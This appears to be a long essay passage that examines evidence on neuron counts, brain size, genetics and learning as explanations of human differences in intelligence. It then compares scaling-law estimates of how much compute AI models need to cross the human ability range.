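In 2020, Danish researchers compared neuron counts with IQ in 50 men. The brains came from their laboratory's collection, and the scores came from Børge Priens Prøve, the test that Denmark gives to potential conscripts. Counting by stereology, the researchers found no correlation between IQ and the number of neurons in the neocortex. IQ also did not correlate with the number of glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, or with the volume of the main areas of grey and white matter. It correlated weakly with brain weight. Scott Alexander missed this study in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, where he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had counted the neurons of people whose IQ was known.

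This is the only direct evidence, and 50 men are too few to settle the matter. A measured correlation of zero in a group that size has a margin of error of about ±0.28. If neuron number correlated with IQ at 0.24, as brain volume does, a study of 50 people would fail to detect the correlation about six times in ten. Detecting it reliably would take around 135 brains, each with a test score.

The result makes a strong link unlikely. Even at a correlation of 0.28, someone with 17% more neurons than average would score only about 4 IQ points higher, or a quarter of a point for each extra 1% of neurons. Two people at opposite ends of the Danish range, one with more than twice as many neurons as the other, would differ by about 20 points on average. Errors in the counts could mean the true slope is somewhat steeper, but probably not several times as steep.

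Volume may also be a poor proxy for the number of neurons, although Lee and Morris suggested using it as one. Goriely obtained the data on the five elderly women and saw no clear relation between brain mass and neuron number. The lightest brain, at 1,014 g, had 72.0 billion neurons, nearly as many as any of the others. Five brains are too few to settle the question, and Castro-Fonseca and colleagues did find more neurons in heavier lobes. But studies of mice and chickens also found weak relations. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports that the mass of a brain structure in mice is only poorly correlated with its number of neurons, because individuals with more cells tend to have smaller cells. *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions* reports that forebrain mass accounts for just 19% of the variance in the number of forebrain neurons in chickens.

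*Resilience of Neural Cellularity to the Influence of Low Educational Level* (Carvalho de Morais, de Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used schooling in place of a test score. It compared 26 middle-aged men, some with at least eight years of school and the others with four or fewer. The better-schooled men had heavier brains, averaging 1,386 g against 1,267 g, but here too the extra mass did not come with extra neurons in the one region studied, the inner temporal lobe, which is important for memory. They had 0.30 billion neurons there, against 0.39 billion in the less-schooled men, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence, because the researchers estimated that the study had only a 29% chance of detecting a difference in neurons.

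### Larger and faster cells

If people with higher IQ scores do not have noticeably more neurons, their neurons may differ in other ways. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) studied living neurons from surgical patients. Surgeons in Amsterdam who treat epilepsy and brain tumours often have to remove some healthy tissue from the temporal lobe to reach the area they are treating. The researchers collected this tissue from 46 patients who had taken a full Wechsler IQ test shortly before the operation. They got it to their laboratory within 15 minutes, cut it into slices and kept it alive.

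Researchers studied pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, which receive signals through branches called dendrites. They filled 72 of these cells from 25 patients with dye, traced every dendrite and added up the lengths. Total dendrite length, typically about 15 mm per cell, had a correlation of 0.51 with the patient's IQ.

They also built computer models of the 72 cells to find out how longer dendrites help. The larger model neurons could time their pulses to match inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while the smaller ones could do so only up to about 200. Recordings from 129 real neurons, from 31 patients, were consistent with this. When a neuron fires quickly, its pulses rise less and less steeply. These later pulses kept 84% of the initial steepness in patients with an IQ above 100 and 74% in those below 100. Their steepness had a correlation of 0.46 with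 IQ.

A correlation of 0.51 would make dendrites a far better predictor of IQ than brain volume. But with 25 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.14 to 0.75, and the researchers typically had only two traced neurons per patient. The first MRI study of brain volume and IQ also found a correlation of 0.51, about twice that in later, larger studies.

The patients were also unusual. Their IQs ranged from 62 to 125, and 41 of the 46 were taking antiseizure drugs, some of which can slow thinking. Goriounova and colleagues found no sign that the length of the illness or the frequency of seizures was related to IQ or to any property of the cells. That is reassuring, but the sample was too small to detect modest effects.

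In 2021 the same group (Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues, *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*) measured the six layers of the cortex separately in tissue from 59 patients. In the left temporal lobe, which is important for language, layers 2 and 3 together were about 1.12 mm thick in patients with a verbal IQ above 90 and 0.84 mm in those below. The other layers hardly differed, nor did layers 2 and 3 on the right. In a separate set of 16 patients, thicker layers had larger neurons spaced further apart, but a similar number of neurons in layer 3. If this holds in general, a person can have more cortex without having more neurons, which would fit the Danish result.

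However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Among the 16 patients with left-sided tissue, the thickness of the two layers had a correlation of 0.8 with verbal IQ. Chou and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that cortical thickness hardly mattered for scores on a two-minute reasoning test. The two findings do not quite contradict each other, because Chou's scans could not separate the layers and the reasoning test was not a verbal IQ test. Still, an effect that large in the language areas should have been at least partly visible in the scans.

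According to the review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, scientists in Europe and Russia began collecting the brains of famous people in the 1830s, hoping to find something special in them, but learned little. Brain size did not explain their achievements. Byron's brain reportedly weighed 2.2 kg, and that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize for literature, weighed 1.1 kg.

Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 g, a little under the average for men. In 1985 the neuroscientist Marian Diamond and colleagues compared four small areas of it with the same areas in 11 other men, and found that Einstein had more glial cells per neuron in one area. With four comparisons, one difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference was real, it might have been a result of fifty years of physics rather than a cause of his ability.

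### Chimpanzees, whales and elephants

Neuron number seems to matter much more between species than within one. In the same post, Alexander notes that it predicts animal intelligence better than brain size does. Crows and parrots, for instance, are very clever and have tiny brains packed with tiny neurons.

The relationship between brain size and neuron count differs between groups of animals. In rodents, species with larger brains have larger, more thinly spread neurons, so a brain twice as large has well under twice as many neurons. In primates, neurons are about the same size in larger-brained species, so the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass. Herculano-Houzel and Azevedo found that humans fit the primate pattern, and concluded that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

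The chimpanzee comparison matters most for Yudkowsky's line. Pittella's review gives an average chimpanzee brain weight of 390 g and a count of 7.4 billion cortical neurons, the latter from a single female. A human brain of 1,400 g is 3.6 times as heavy, so if neuron count rose in proportion to brain weight, humans would have about 27 billion cortical neurons. Pittella reports an estimate of 24 billion from a more careful version of this rule. Both estimates are higher than the average of any human series. Goriely objects that researchers build such scaling laws on a handful of brains per species and then use them as if they were measurements.

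Depending on the human series, people have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as the one chimpanzee. The person with the fewest neurons in the count by Castro-Fonseca and colleagues had 7.2 billion, slightly fewer than the chimpanzee, and had shown no sign of mental decline. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different laboratories and the human count leaves out part of the temporal lobe. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the number of cortical neurons explains why people can talk and chimpanzees can't.

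Neuron counts in whales strengthen this doubt. Walløe and colleagues list 2.8 billion neocortical neurons for the rhesus macaque, 13 billion for the minke whale and 15 billion for the harbour porpoise, whose brain weighs only 413 g. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) then reported more neocortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, than in any mammal studied until then, including humans. The same Copenhagen laboratory had counted the 94 Danes, so a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain the result. An older summary, *Evolution of the brain and intelligence*, put the human count slightly above those of whales and elephants.

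*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human has, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours (BrainFacts, *Does Brain Size Matter?*).

Someone who believes that neuron number drives intelligence can explain the pilot whale in two ways. It may be more intelligent than it can show, since an animal without hands has few ways to demonstrate reasoning. Signal speed may also matter. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* identifies the number of cortical neurons and the speed of signals between them as the factors that correlate best with intelligence across species, and a large whale brain could have many neurons but slow signals. Human neurons may also differ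 in kind, which would make a human brain more than a scaled-up monkey brain. Goriounova and colleagues found that human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have dendrites three times as large as those of macaques or mice.

### The smallest human brain and the chimpanzee's

Alexander has also observed that the largest and smallest normal human brains differ about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. In Pittella's review, which has the weights to check this, brains ranged from 900 g to 1,720 g among 1,130 human adults and from 308 g to 458 g among 42 captive chimpanzees.

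The largest human brain was therefore 1.9 times as heavy as the smallest, which was 2.3 times as heavy as the average chimpanzee's and 2.0 times as heavy as the largest chimpanzee's. Alexander is about right on the ratios. In grams, however, the human range is wider than the gap between the smallest human brain and the average chimpanzee's, at 820 g against 510 g. These extremes may slightly exaggerate the human range, because the sample of 1,130 included old people and brains lose about a tenth of their weight after 65. The scans give similar ratios. A brain three SD above the average human volume is 1.8 times as large as one three SD below it, which is about twice as large as a chimpanzee's.

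Neuron counts show the same pattern as brain size if the human counts come from the Danish data. The highest human count was 2.2 times the lowest, and the lowest was 2.0 times the chimpanzee's. On a logarithmic scale of brain size or neuron count, the chimpanzee, the smallest-brained person and the largest-brained person would be nearly evenly spaced. In the second of Yudkowsky's drawings, by contrast, the village idiot and Einstein are almost on top of each other.

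But such a line is a poor guide to ability. The scan data suggest that nearly doubling the size of a human brain goes with about 22 more IQ points. A small-brained person's brain is larger than a chimpanzee's by roughly the same ratio, and that difference goes with language, arithmetic and everything else people can teach one another. Either the extra tissue in a large human brain adds much less ability than the extra tissue our ancestors gained, or most of the step from ape to human came from changes other than size. Pittella lists several candidates for such changes, including more varied cell architecture in the cortex and many more connections between its regions. Either way, the gap between chimpanzees and humans can't be used to convert differences in brain mass or neuron count among humans into differences in ability.

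## Genes, mutations and why similar brains differ in ability

Brain size and neuron number account for little of the difference in ability between people, so anyone defending the narrow-range claim has to point to some other small physical difference, most naturally in DNA. Katja Grace accepts that human brains are nearly alike, but argues that this is very weak evidence about how quickly AI will cross the human range.

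### Slow cars with broken fuel tanks

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) describes a yard full of rocket cars that look the same. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. A motor enthusiast is building a car from scratch, and it is still a little slower than the slowest car in the yard. The enthusiast reasons that the homemade car will soon be fast too, because the cars in the yard are so similar.

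A rocket car may be slow because its fuel tank is broken. Grace estimates that it could be made fast in an afternoon, because it already contains almost all the necessary design work, while a homemade car contains hardly any and would take two centuries. Similarly, the smartest people may have better copies of a design that everyone shares.

Grace's extreme case is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the ability level of a dead human long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living humans. A commenter objected that electrical activity matters most and a dead brain has none. Grace replied that clever and dull brains must also differ in important ways that their structure does not show.

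The objection is compatible with much of the narrow-range argument. Brains can be nearly alike, and the small differences between them can still produce large differences in ability. But it doesn't follow that a small addition to a machine does what a small addition to a brain does. A machine that performs like a dull person need not share a genius's underlying design, so a small repair may not make it perform like a genius.

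The commenter who raised the objection about dead brains also asked whether computers might improve quickly through better implementations of their existing design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best that many well-funded people have managed to build, and it would be strange if they had a good design but only broken versions of it. That seems right as a rule, though engineers do sometimes find a bug that has been limiting a system's performance.

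None of this shows that the human range is wide. Scott Alexander complained in Slate Star Codex that the explanation doesn't resolve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a slow crossing.

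### Why mutation keeps people different

Grace also argues that people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve the brain. Cells copy DNA imperfectly, so each child has dozens of mutations that neither parent had. Most are harmless, but those that have an effect usually do harm, because a random change to a working machine seldom improves it. People with harmful mutations have, on average, slightly fewer surviving children, so natural selection keeps removing these mutations while new ones keep appearing.

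Suppose each child receives on average *U* new harmful mutations, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the existing ones in each generation. The average number per person, *n*, stops changing when gains equal losses:

U = s × n, so n = U ÷ s

If *U* is 0.1 and *s* is 2%, the average person carries five harmful mutations. Some people inherit two and others nine. If each one lowers IQ by 3 points, this variation alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 points (3 × √5).

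The value of 0.1 is realistic for the most damaging kind of mutation. The supplement to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, a 2026 paper on British children, gives mutation rates that imply about one new gene-disabling mutation for every ten children. The same ten children would have about seven more new mutations that each change a single building block of a protein, many of them harmless.

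The spread in ability therefore depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the damage that a typical mutation does. The difficulty of designing a better brain does not affect the spread, so AI Impacts considers the differences between people poor evidence of how hard that would be. Grace allows that the inference would be stronger if the harm done by a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person.

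### What geneticists have found

The theory is sound, but it takes evidence to show whether harmful mutations cause most of the actual spread. Geneticists start from heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences within a particular group of people. Deary and colleagues put the heritability of intelligence at about 50% across all ages in twin and family studies, with higher figures for adults than for children. These studies compare relatives, so they can't show which pieces of DNA are responsible.

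DNA data show that a very large number of genetic variants matter. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports 550 places in the genome where a common variant goes with slightly higher or lower scores on UK Biobank's short reasoning test. A common variant is one that makes up at least 1% of the copies in the population, and such variants typically shift scores by less than 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points. The study estimated scores from 82 other measurements for people in the sample who had never taken the test. With actual scores alone, it found 390 places.

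Rare damaging variants have much larger effects. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, identified eight genes in which a disabling variant lowers adult test scores, slows reactions or shortens education. Van den Berg and colleagues raised the number to 26 for the reasoning test. Damage to any of the 26 lowered scores by roughly 0.25 to 1 SD, or 4 to 15 IQ points. These variants correspond to the broken fuel tanks in Grace's analogy, and most carriers are not ill enough to have a diagnosis.

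But few people have these variants. The carriers that van den Berg and colleagues list for all 26 genes add up to about one participant in 200. If each carrier scores half a standard deviation lower, the variants explain only about 0.1% of the variance in scores (0.005 × 0.5²).

The total effect across all genes is larger but still small. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of the genome explain 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. They also measured the effect in childhood, using 6,495 children from the Bristol area with IQ scores at ages 4, 8 and 16. Each child's burden score counted the genes with a rare damaging variant, giving more weight to genes in which selection removes such variants fastest. The score explained 1.4% of the variance in IQ at age 4, and the association weakened as the children grew up.

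Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank participants, including the roughly 98% of DNA that does not code for proteins. The table compares their results for the reasoning test with the others.

| What the estimate covers | Share of variance in test scores |
|---|---|
| All genetic differences, from twins and families (Deary and colleagues) | about 50% |
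| All genetic differences, from relatives in UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | 41% |
| Common and rare variants, from whole genomes (Wainschtein and colleagues) | 33% |
| Common variants alone, same test (van den Berg and colleagues) | 22% |
| Rare damaging variants in genes, age 4 (Malawsky and colleagues) | 1.4% |

The size of these estimates is disputed. UK Biobank's test is short and therefore noisy, which lowers all of its figures. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that correcting for the noise raises the 33% to about 55%. But The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that the uncorrected estimate was around half, and fell to a third as Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and for where in Britain people came from. Further adjustment might lower it again.

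The split between common and rare variants matters more here than the overall level. The gap between 33% and 22% suggests that rare variants supply about a third of the heritable part, although the two figures come from different methods. Wainschtein and colleagues found that rare variants supplied a bit over a fifth on average across 34 traits. The share was highest, at 43%, for years of education, the trait closest to intelligence. The 1% for coding variants may also be too low, because researchers usually estimate it by lumping together all the rare variants in a gene. *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* reports that this loses 79% of the signal on average across other traits. If the loss were the same for intelligence, the 1% would become about 5%.

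Some findings fit the balance between mutation and selection well. Malawsky and colleagues show that the more strongly selection has acted against disabled copies of a gene, the more a disabled copy lowers scores in UK Biobank. They also found that inherited gene-disabling variants explained 3.5 times as much of the variance in children's IQ as new ones. The balance predicts a similar ratio if selection removes a fifth of the copies each generation, because a mutation then lasts five generations on average and four in five carriers have inherited it.

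An earlier Scottish study of 1,596 people, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no link between the number of rare variants and ability at age 11 or in old age. It counted harmless variants along with harmful ones, which would hide most of the effect.

Genetic damage also matters more at the bottom of the ability range. At age 4, the burden of gene-disabling variants was 3.9 times as strongly associated with IQ among the lowest-scoring 5% of children as among the highest-scoring 5%, but this difference had disappeared by age 16. Grace's broken car analogy fits the village idiot better than it fits the gap between an average person and Einstein.

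### Many small settings

Common variants account for most of the heritable variation in ability, so the strict version of Grace's explanation, that people differ because of recent harmful mutations, is probably wrong. A looser version could still be right, in which many common variants are slightly harmful. A variant that lowers IQ by a tenth of a point hardly changes how many children its carrier has, so selection barely acts on it and chance can make it common. Other common variants may be neutral, or may help in some other part of life.

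Either way, human brains seem to have their major parts intact but carry thousands of small genetic flaws. This supports the narrow-range claim a little better than broken major parts would. If thousands of adjustments each help slightly, no single hard invention separates the village idiot from Einstein, and engineers make adjustments all the time. This is close to the exception that Grace allowed.

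However, the settings only help because the rest of the brain is already there. They suggest that a machine would cross the human range quickly if its design were as good as the brain's but its settings were poor. An AI that enters the human range is more likely to have a worse design that its builders have tuned as well as they can, and human genetics is no guide to how fast that machine would cross. AI Impacts suggests it would be more useful to know whether people who spend more energy on thinking are much cleverer, because if they are, scaling up machines would probably help a lot too. The genetic evidence that brain size affects ability is of this kind, but it points to a small effect.

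### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

According to Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, the physicist Stephen Hsu used the same genetics to calculate that genetic engineering carried to its logical conclusion could create people "a hundred standard deviations above average". Alexander translates this as an IQ of about 1,000, although at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600.

Suppose 5,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, each with a good and a bad variant that are equally common and have equal effects. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a person's genes are like 10,000 coin tosses, with heads for each good variant. People average 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average, but this is so unlikely that nobody has ever come close.

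People are also genetically close to one another in this model. Someone three SD below average has 4,850 heads and someone three SD above has 5,150, a difference of 3% of the tosses. Genetically, this closely resembles Yudkowsky's second drawing.

The weak point is the assumption that the effects keep adding up. They do seem to among living people. Deary and colleagues cite a study in which dominance, the main way the effects of two copies of a gene can fail to add up, accounted for less than 4% of the variance in complex traits, and Chen and colleagues found that rare and common variants contribute additively. But nearly all of those people were within a few standard deviations of average. Height also depends on thousands of small variants, and with an SD of 7 cm, the same calculation would give a man almost nine metres tall, too large to stand up.

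Hsu's conclusion could hold even if the estimate is far too high. A tenth of it would still be ten SD, or an IQ of 250, while the highest expected among eight billion people is a little over six. The estimate is therefore some evidence that intelligence above Einstein's is possible, but it has little bearing on how fast AI crosses the human range, since engineers don't have a list of 5,000 settings to change in a machine. Alexander did see an implication for speed, suggesting that if evolution took humans so far beyond the apes in so short a time, intelligence may be like the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

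### Learning and practice

Another possible explanation, besides genes, is that people start with much the same ability to learn and end up far apart because they have learned different things. A commenter on Alexander's post argued that someone who sees physics as meaningless symbols would need billions of years of combining them at random to reproduce Einstein's work, but that once they understand the physical content, following one of his papers takes less raw computation than recognising the letters on the page. Experts group small pieces into larger ones, then group those again, and the advantage multiplies with each layer. Alexander replied that the puzzle concerns tasks that both people understand, such as completing a visual pattern, where one of them still does far better.

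On tests of general ability, the evidence favours Alexander. Scores at age 11 and at about 80 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7, according to Deary and colleagues, even though people lead very different lives in between. They also find that schooling probably raises intelligence, but only slightly. Home background matters as well. When Malawsky and colleagues put parents' education and the children's own common genetic variants into one model, the two had similar-sized associations with IQ, though the link with parents' education may not be causal.

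Heritability estimates can't show how much a skill depends on practice. Deary and colleagues stress that an estimate applies to one group at one time, and nearly everyone in these samples went to school. In a country where half the children never learned to read, schooling would explain much more of the variation. In chess or physics, practice must account for most of the difference between a beginner and an expert, because an untrained person can hardly do the task at all. László Polgár set out to raise chess champions and taught all three of his daughters from early childhood. Two became grandmasters and the third an international master. Judit, the strongest, reached the world's top ten but never became world champion. Early training gave the sisters most of their skill, and something else seems to have determined how much further each one got.

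If much of the human range of ability comes from learning, AI could cross it quickly for a reason unrelated to how similar human brains are. A machine that learned as well as an ordinary person could study day and night, and its owners could copy the result to any number of other machines. The hard part would be building a machine that learns that well, and we can't estimate how long that would take from the gap between a beginner and an expert.

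## Converting brain size into computing power

Forecasters can estimate the width of the human ability range by treating a person with a larger brain like a larger AI model and calculating how much more computation that model would need. The conversion relies on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as they grow.

### Scaling laws and Millidge's puzzle

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss follows a power law, so multiplying the computation used by a given factor cuts the loss by a roughly constant proportion. If a tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 20%, another tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by about 20%.

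Developers get the most from a budget by increasing a model's parameters and the amount of training text in proportion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they are a little like the strengths of the connections between neurons. The computation is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and a hundred times the computation.

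*Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a 2022 post by AI researcher Beren Millidge, points out that these laws make the differences between people hard to explain. The largest normal human brain has less than twice the volume of the smallest. In the example above, doubling a model's parameters, and so quadrupling its computation, would reduce loss by only 13%. Yet according to Millidge, people three SD above average in IQ make most intellectual advances, while people three SD below struggle with simple mental tasks.

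Millidge suggested four explanations and was not confident in any of them. One is that loss may be a misleading measure of ability. If many tasks become possible within a narrow band of loss, and human brains fall within that band, tiny differences in loss would produce large differences in what people can do. Another is that the differences between people may really be tiny, and look large only because psychologists test the abilities on which people vary. Millidge doubted that this was a complete explanation, because whether someone can invent new technology is a real difference.

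People may also differ because of harmful mutations, which might make brain signals noisier. A person without these mutations would then be more intelligent than anyone alive, and a machine with as much computing power as a brain might be too. Or some people's brains may have a design that turns size into ability more efficiently. Millidge thought this unlikely, because differences in design should come in jumps and IQ varies smoothly. A commenter suggested that brains might instead differ in settings such as how quickly connections change during learning, and Millidge agreed that this was more likely. This explanation also fits the genetic evidence, in which thousands of common variants each have a tiny effect.

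If small differences in loss cause large differences in ability, AI will need little extra computation to cross the human range. But if people differ because of damage or settings, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is not literally a difference in computation, and we can only ask how much computation would make up for it.

### A genius as a brain with six times the neurons

In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), the LessWrong user tickybob (2025) asked how much the number of neurons would have to vary between people to produce the spread of intelligence we see, if people differed in nothing else.

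1. Estimates of the SD of neuron counts in the human cortex range from 10% to 17% of the average. Tickybob used 17%.
2. Differences in the volume inside the skull account for 5% to 15% of the variance in intelligence scores. Tickybob used 5%, which is a correlation of 0.224 (the square root of 0.05), and assumed that volume is a fair proxy for the number of neurons.
3. For neurons to account for all of the variance, their SD would have to be 4.47 times larger (1 ÷ 0.224), or 76% of the average.
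4. Among ten billion people, the most intelligent should be about 6.5 SD above average, which is an IQ of 198.
5. That person would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the average number of neurons, or about 6 times.
6. A language model with 6 times the parameters needs about 36 times the computation.

A factor of 36 is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Tickybob noted that this is slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and concluded that AI might go from human level to far beyond it in a few years at most. Tickybob called the calculation a toy model and admitted that it was easy to find flaws in it.

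Tickybob also thought that the choice of 5% made little difference. That is roughly true within the stated range, since 15% would give 3.9 times the neurons and 15 times the computation. But these percentages are for brain volume, and the Danish study of neuron counts found no correlation with IQ. The method divides by the correlation, so the estimate grows rapidly as the correlation approaches zero. A correlation of 0.1 would give the genius 12 times the average number of neurons and 145 times the computation, and a correlation of zero would give no finite answer.

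### Adding or multiplying

The calculation adds 76% of the average neuron count for each SD of intelligence, which gives absurd results below the average. Someone 1.3 SD below average, with an IQ of 80, would have no neurons, and the one person in eleven who scores lower would have a negative number. The model therefore can't describe the low end of the human range.

Alternatively, each SD could multiply the number of neurons. One real SD of neuron count is a factor of 1.17. At a correlation of 0.224, raising intelligence by one SD takes 4.47 of those steps, so raising it by 6.5 SD takes 29. Multiplying 1.17 by itself 29 times gives about 96, so the genius would have 96 times the average number of neurons instead of 6 times. The equivalent model would need about 9,000 times the computation, or 4 orders of magnitude more, instead of 36 times.

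The result here also depends on the exact form of the calculation. Multiplying by 1.76 for each SD of intelligence adds up the 17% steps within each SD and compounds only between SDs, which gives 39 times the neurons and about 1,500 times the computation. Compounding every step, and using the lower estimate of 10% for the spread in neuron counts, gives 16 times the neurons and about 250 times the computation.

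In the comments on the post, niplav argued that if the brain needs many things to work at once, such as enough synapses and good insulation around nerve fibres, their effects may multiply, because a serious failure in any one would ruin the whole. Tickybob replied that test scores follow a bell curve, as one would expect if the effects add up. But as another commenter pointed out, test publishers convert the raw results so that the scores form a bell curve, so the curve is no evidence either way.

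Tickybob also argued that the effects of genes add up. They do, but on the IQ scale. If each extra IQ point corresponded to 5% more effective neurons, a gene that added one point would multiply the number of effective neurons by 1.05, and geneticists would see the same results.

Measurements of real brains can't show whether each standard deviation (SD) in neuron count adds a fixed number of neurons or multiplies the count by a fixed factor, because brains vary too little. Someone three SD above average has 1.51 times the average count under the additive model and 1.60 times under the multiplicative model, and current counting methods can't detect that difference. The multiplicative model is better because it never implies a negative neuron count and because it matches the scaling laws, in which equal ratios of computation bring similar gains. With this correction, tickybob's inputs imply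 a wide human range.

### Greenblatt's estimate from brain size

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many standard deviations of human ability a machine gains when its effective compute is multiplied by ten.

Greenblatt assumes that a one-SD increase in brain size adds 12% to volume and goes with a 0.3 SD increase in IQ. Twenty successive increases of 12% make a brain about ten times as large (1.12²⁰ = 9.6). A tenfold increase in size would therefore go with an IQ increase of 20 × 0.3 = 6 SD, or 90 points.

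This is 6 SD for ten times the compute only if compute grows in proportion to brain size. Developers who made an AI model ten times larger would also train it on ten times as much data, which would take a hundred times the compute. The result would then be 3 SD for each tenfold increase in compute.

Greenblatt also considers synapses, the connections between neurons, which are closer to a model's parameters than neurons are. Larger brains might have more synapses per neuron, since each neuron has more others to connect to. If the number of synapses rose with the square of volume, a brain 12% larger would have 25% more of them, and a tenfold increase would be worth 3 SD. If it rose with volume to the power of 1.5, halfway between proportional and square, the same brain would have 19% more. The post then gives 5 SD for a tenfold increase, but the arithmetic comes to about 4. Its only evidence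 that larger brains have more synapses per neuron is that chimpanzees seem to have fewer than humans.

### What AI models gain from ten times the compute

Greenblatt gives the brain figures less weight than AI models' results on tests designed for people. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Greenblatt converted both models' percentile ranks among human test-takers into standard deviations and subtracted to find the gap between them.

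| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and maths (US college entrance) | 0.5 SD |
| GRE, quantitative (US graduate school entrance) | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT (US law school entrance) | 1.2 SD |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SD |
| AP calculus (US school exam for college credit) | 1.9 SD |

The average is 1.2 SD for 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 1 SD per order of magnitude. This average of five exams is only a rough guide, because the results vary almost fourfold between exams and a model already near the maximum score has little room to improve. OpenAI's later reasoning models fit the pattern. On a programming contest site and a school mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably of a similar size.

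Evidence from Go suggests faster gains. During one training run of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, the program rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours, while its total training compute grew less than threefold. Greenblatt estimates this gain at 1.9 SD, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute. But comparing two moments in one run can exaggerate the speed, and the final version, which used a larger network, seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase, and thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program could not search ahead through possible moves while playing.

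The post's best overall guess is 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute, "with huge error bars". The brain comparison raised this estimate slightly. The post assumes that some of the gain goes into running three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast.

Greenblatt offers a second version in which a tenfold increase in compute improves an AI's rank in a profession twentyfold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. In a profession of two million people, going from the edge of the top quarter to first place would then take 4.4 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with about 3.5 if each order of magnitude adds 1.2 SD. Greenblatt thinks rank is probably the better guide near the top of the human range, and that SDs are better above it.

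A third method compares how success on test questions rises with IQ in people and with compute in AI models. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, notes that AI models typically go from rarely passing a test to nearly always passing it as their effective compute increases about tenfold. On IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If these two transitions are equivalent, ten times the compute is worth about 50 points, or 3.3 SD. The range from three SD below average to three SD above it then spans close to two orders of magnitude of compute, which the post calls surprisingly wide.

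The match between the two transitions is loose. A commenter objected that people design AI tests so that models do not pass them too soon, so the speed at which models pass may reflect test design more than intelligence. The post gives a range of 25 to 100 points. It also cites a project that gave AI models unpublished IQ questions and found gains of only 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. That is 1 to 1.3 SD per order of magnitude, almost the same as Greenblatt's result from exams. The post treats the project's figure as a lower limit, because some questions are much harder for AI than for people, which lowers its total score.

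The table makes the estimates comparable. Its last column gives the compute needed to go from the median person to someone 6.5 SD above the median, the best of ten billion people.

| Estimate | SD gained per tenfold compute | Orders of magnitude to reach 6.5 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Tickybob, each SD adds neurons | 4.2 on average | 1.5 |
| Tickybob, each SD multiplies neurons | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Redwood Research, brain size, compute proportional to size | 6 | 1.1 |
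| Redwood Research, brain size, data growing with size | 3 | 2.2 |
| *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Redwood Research, AI models on human exams | 1 to 1.2 | 5.4 to 6.5 |

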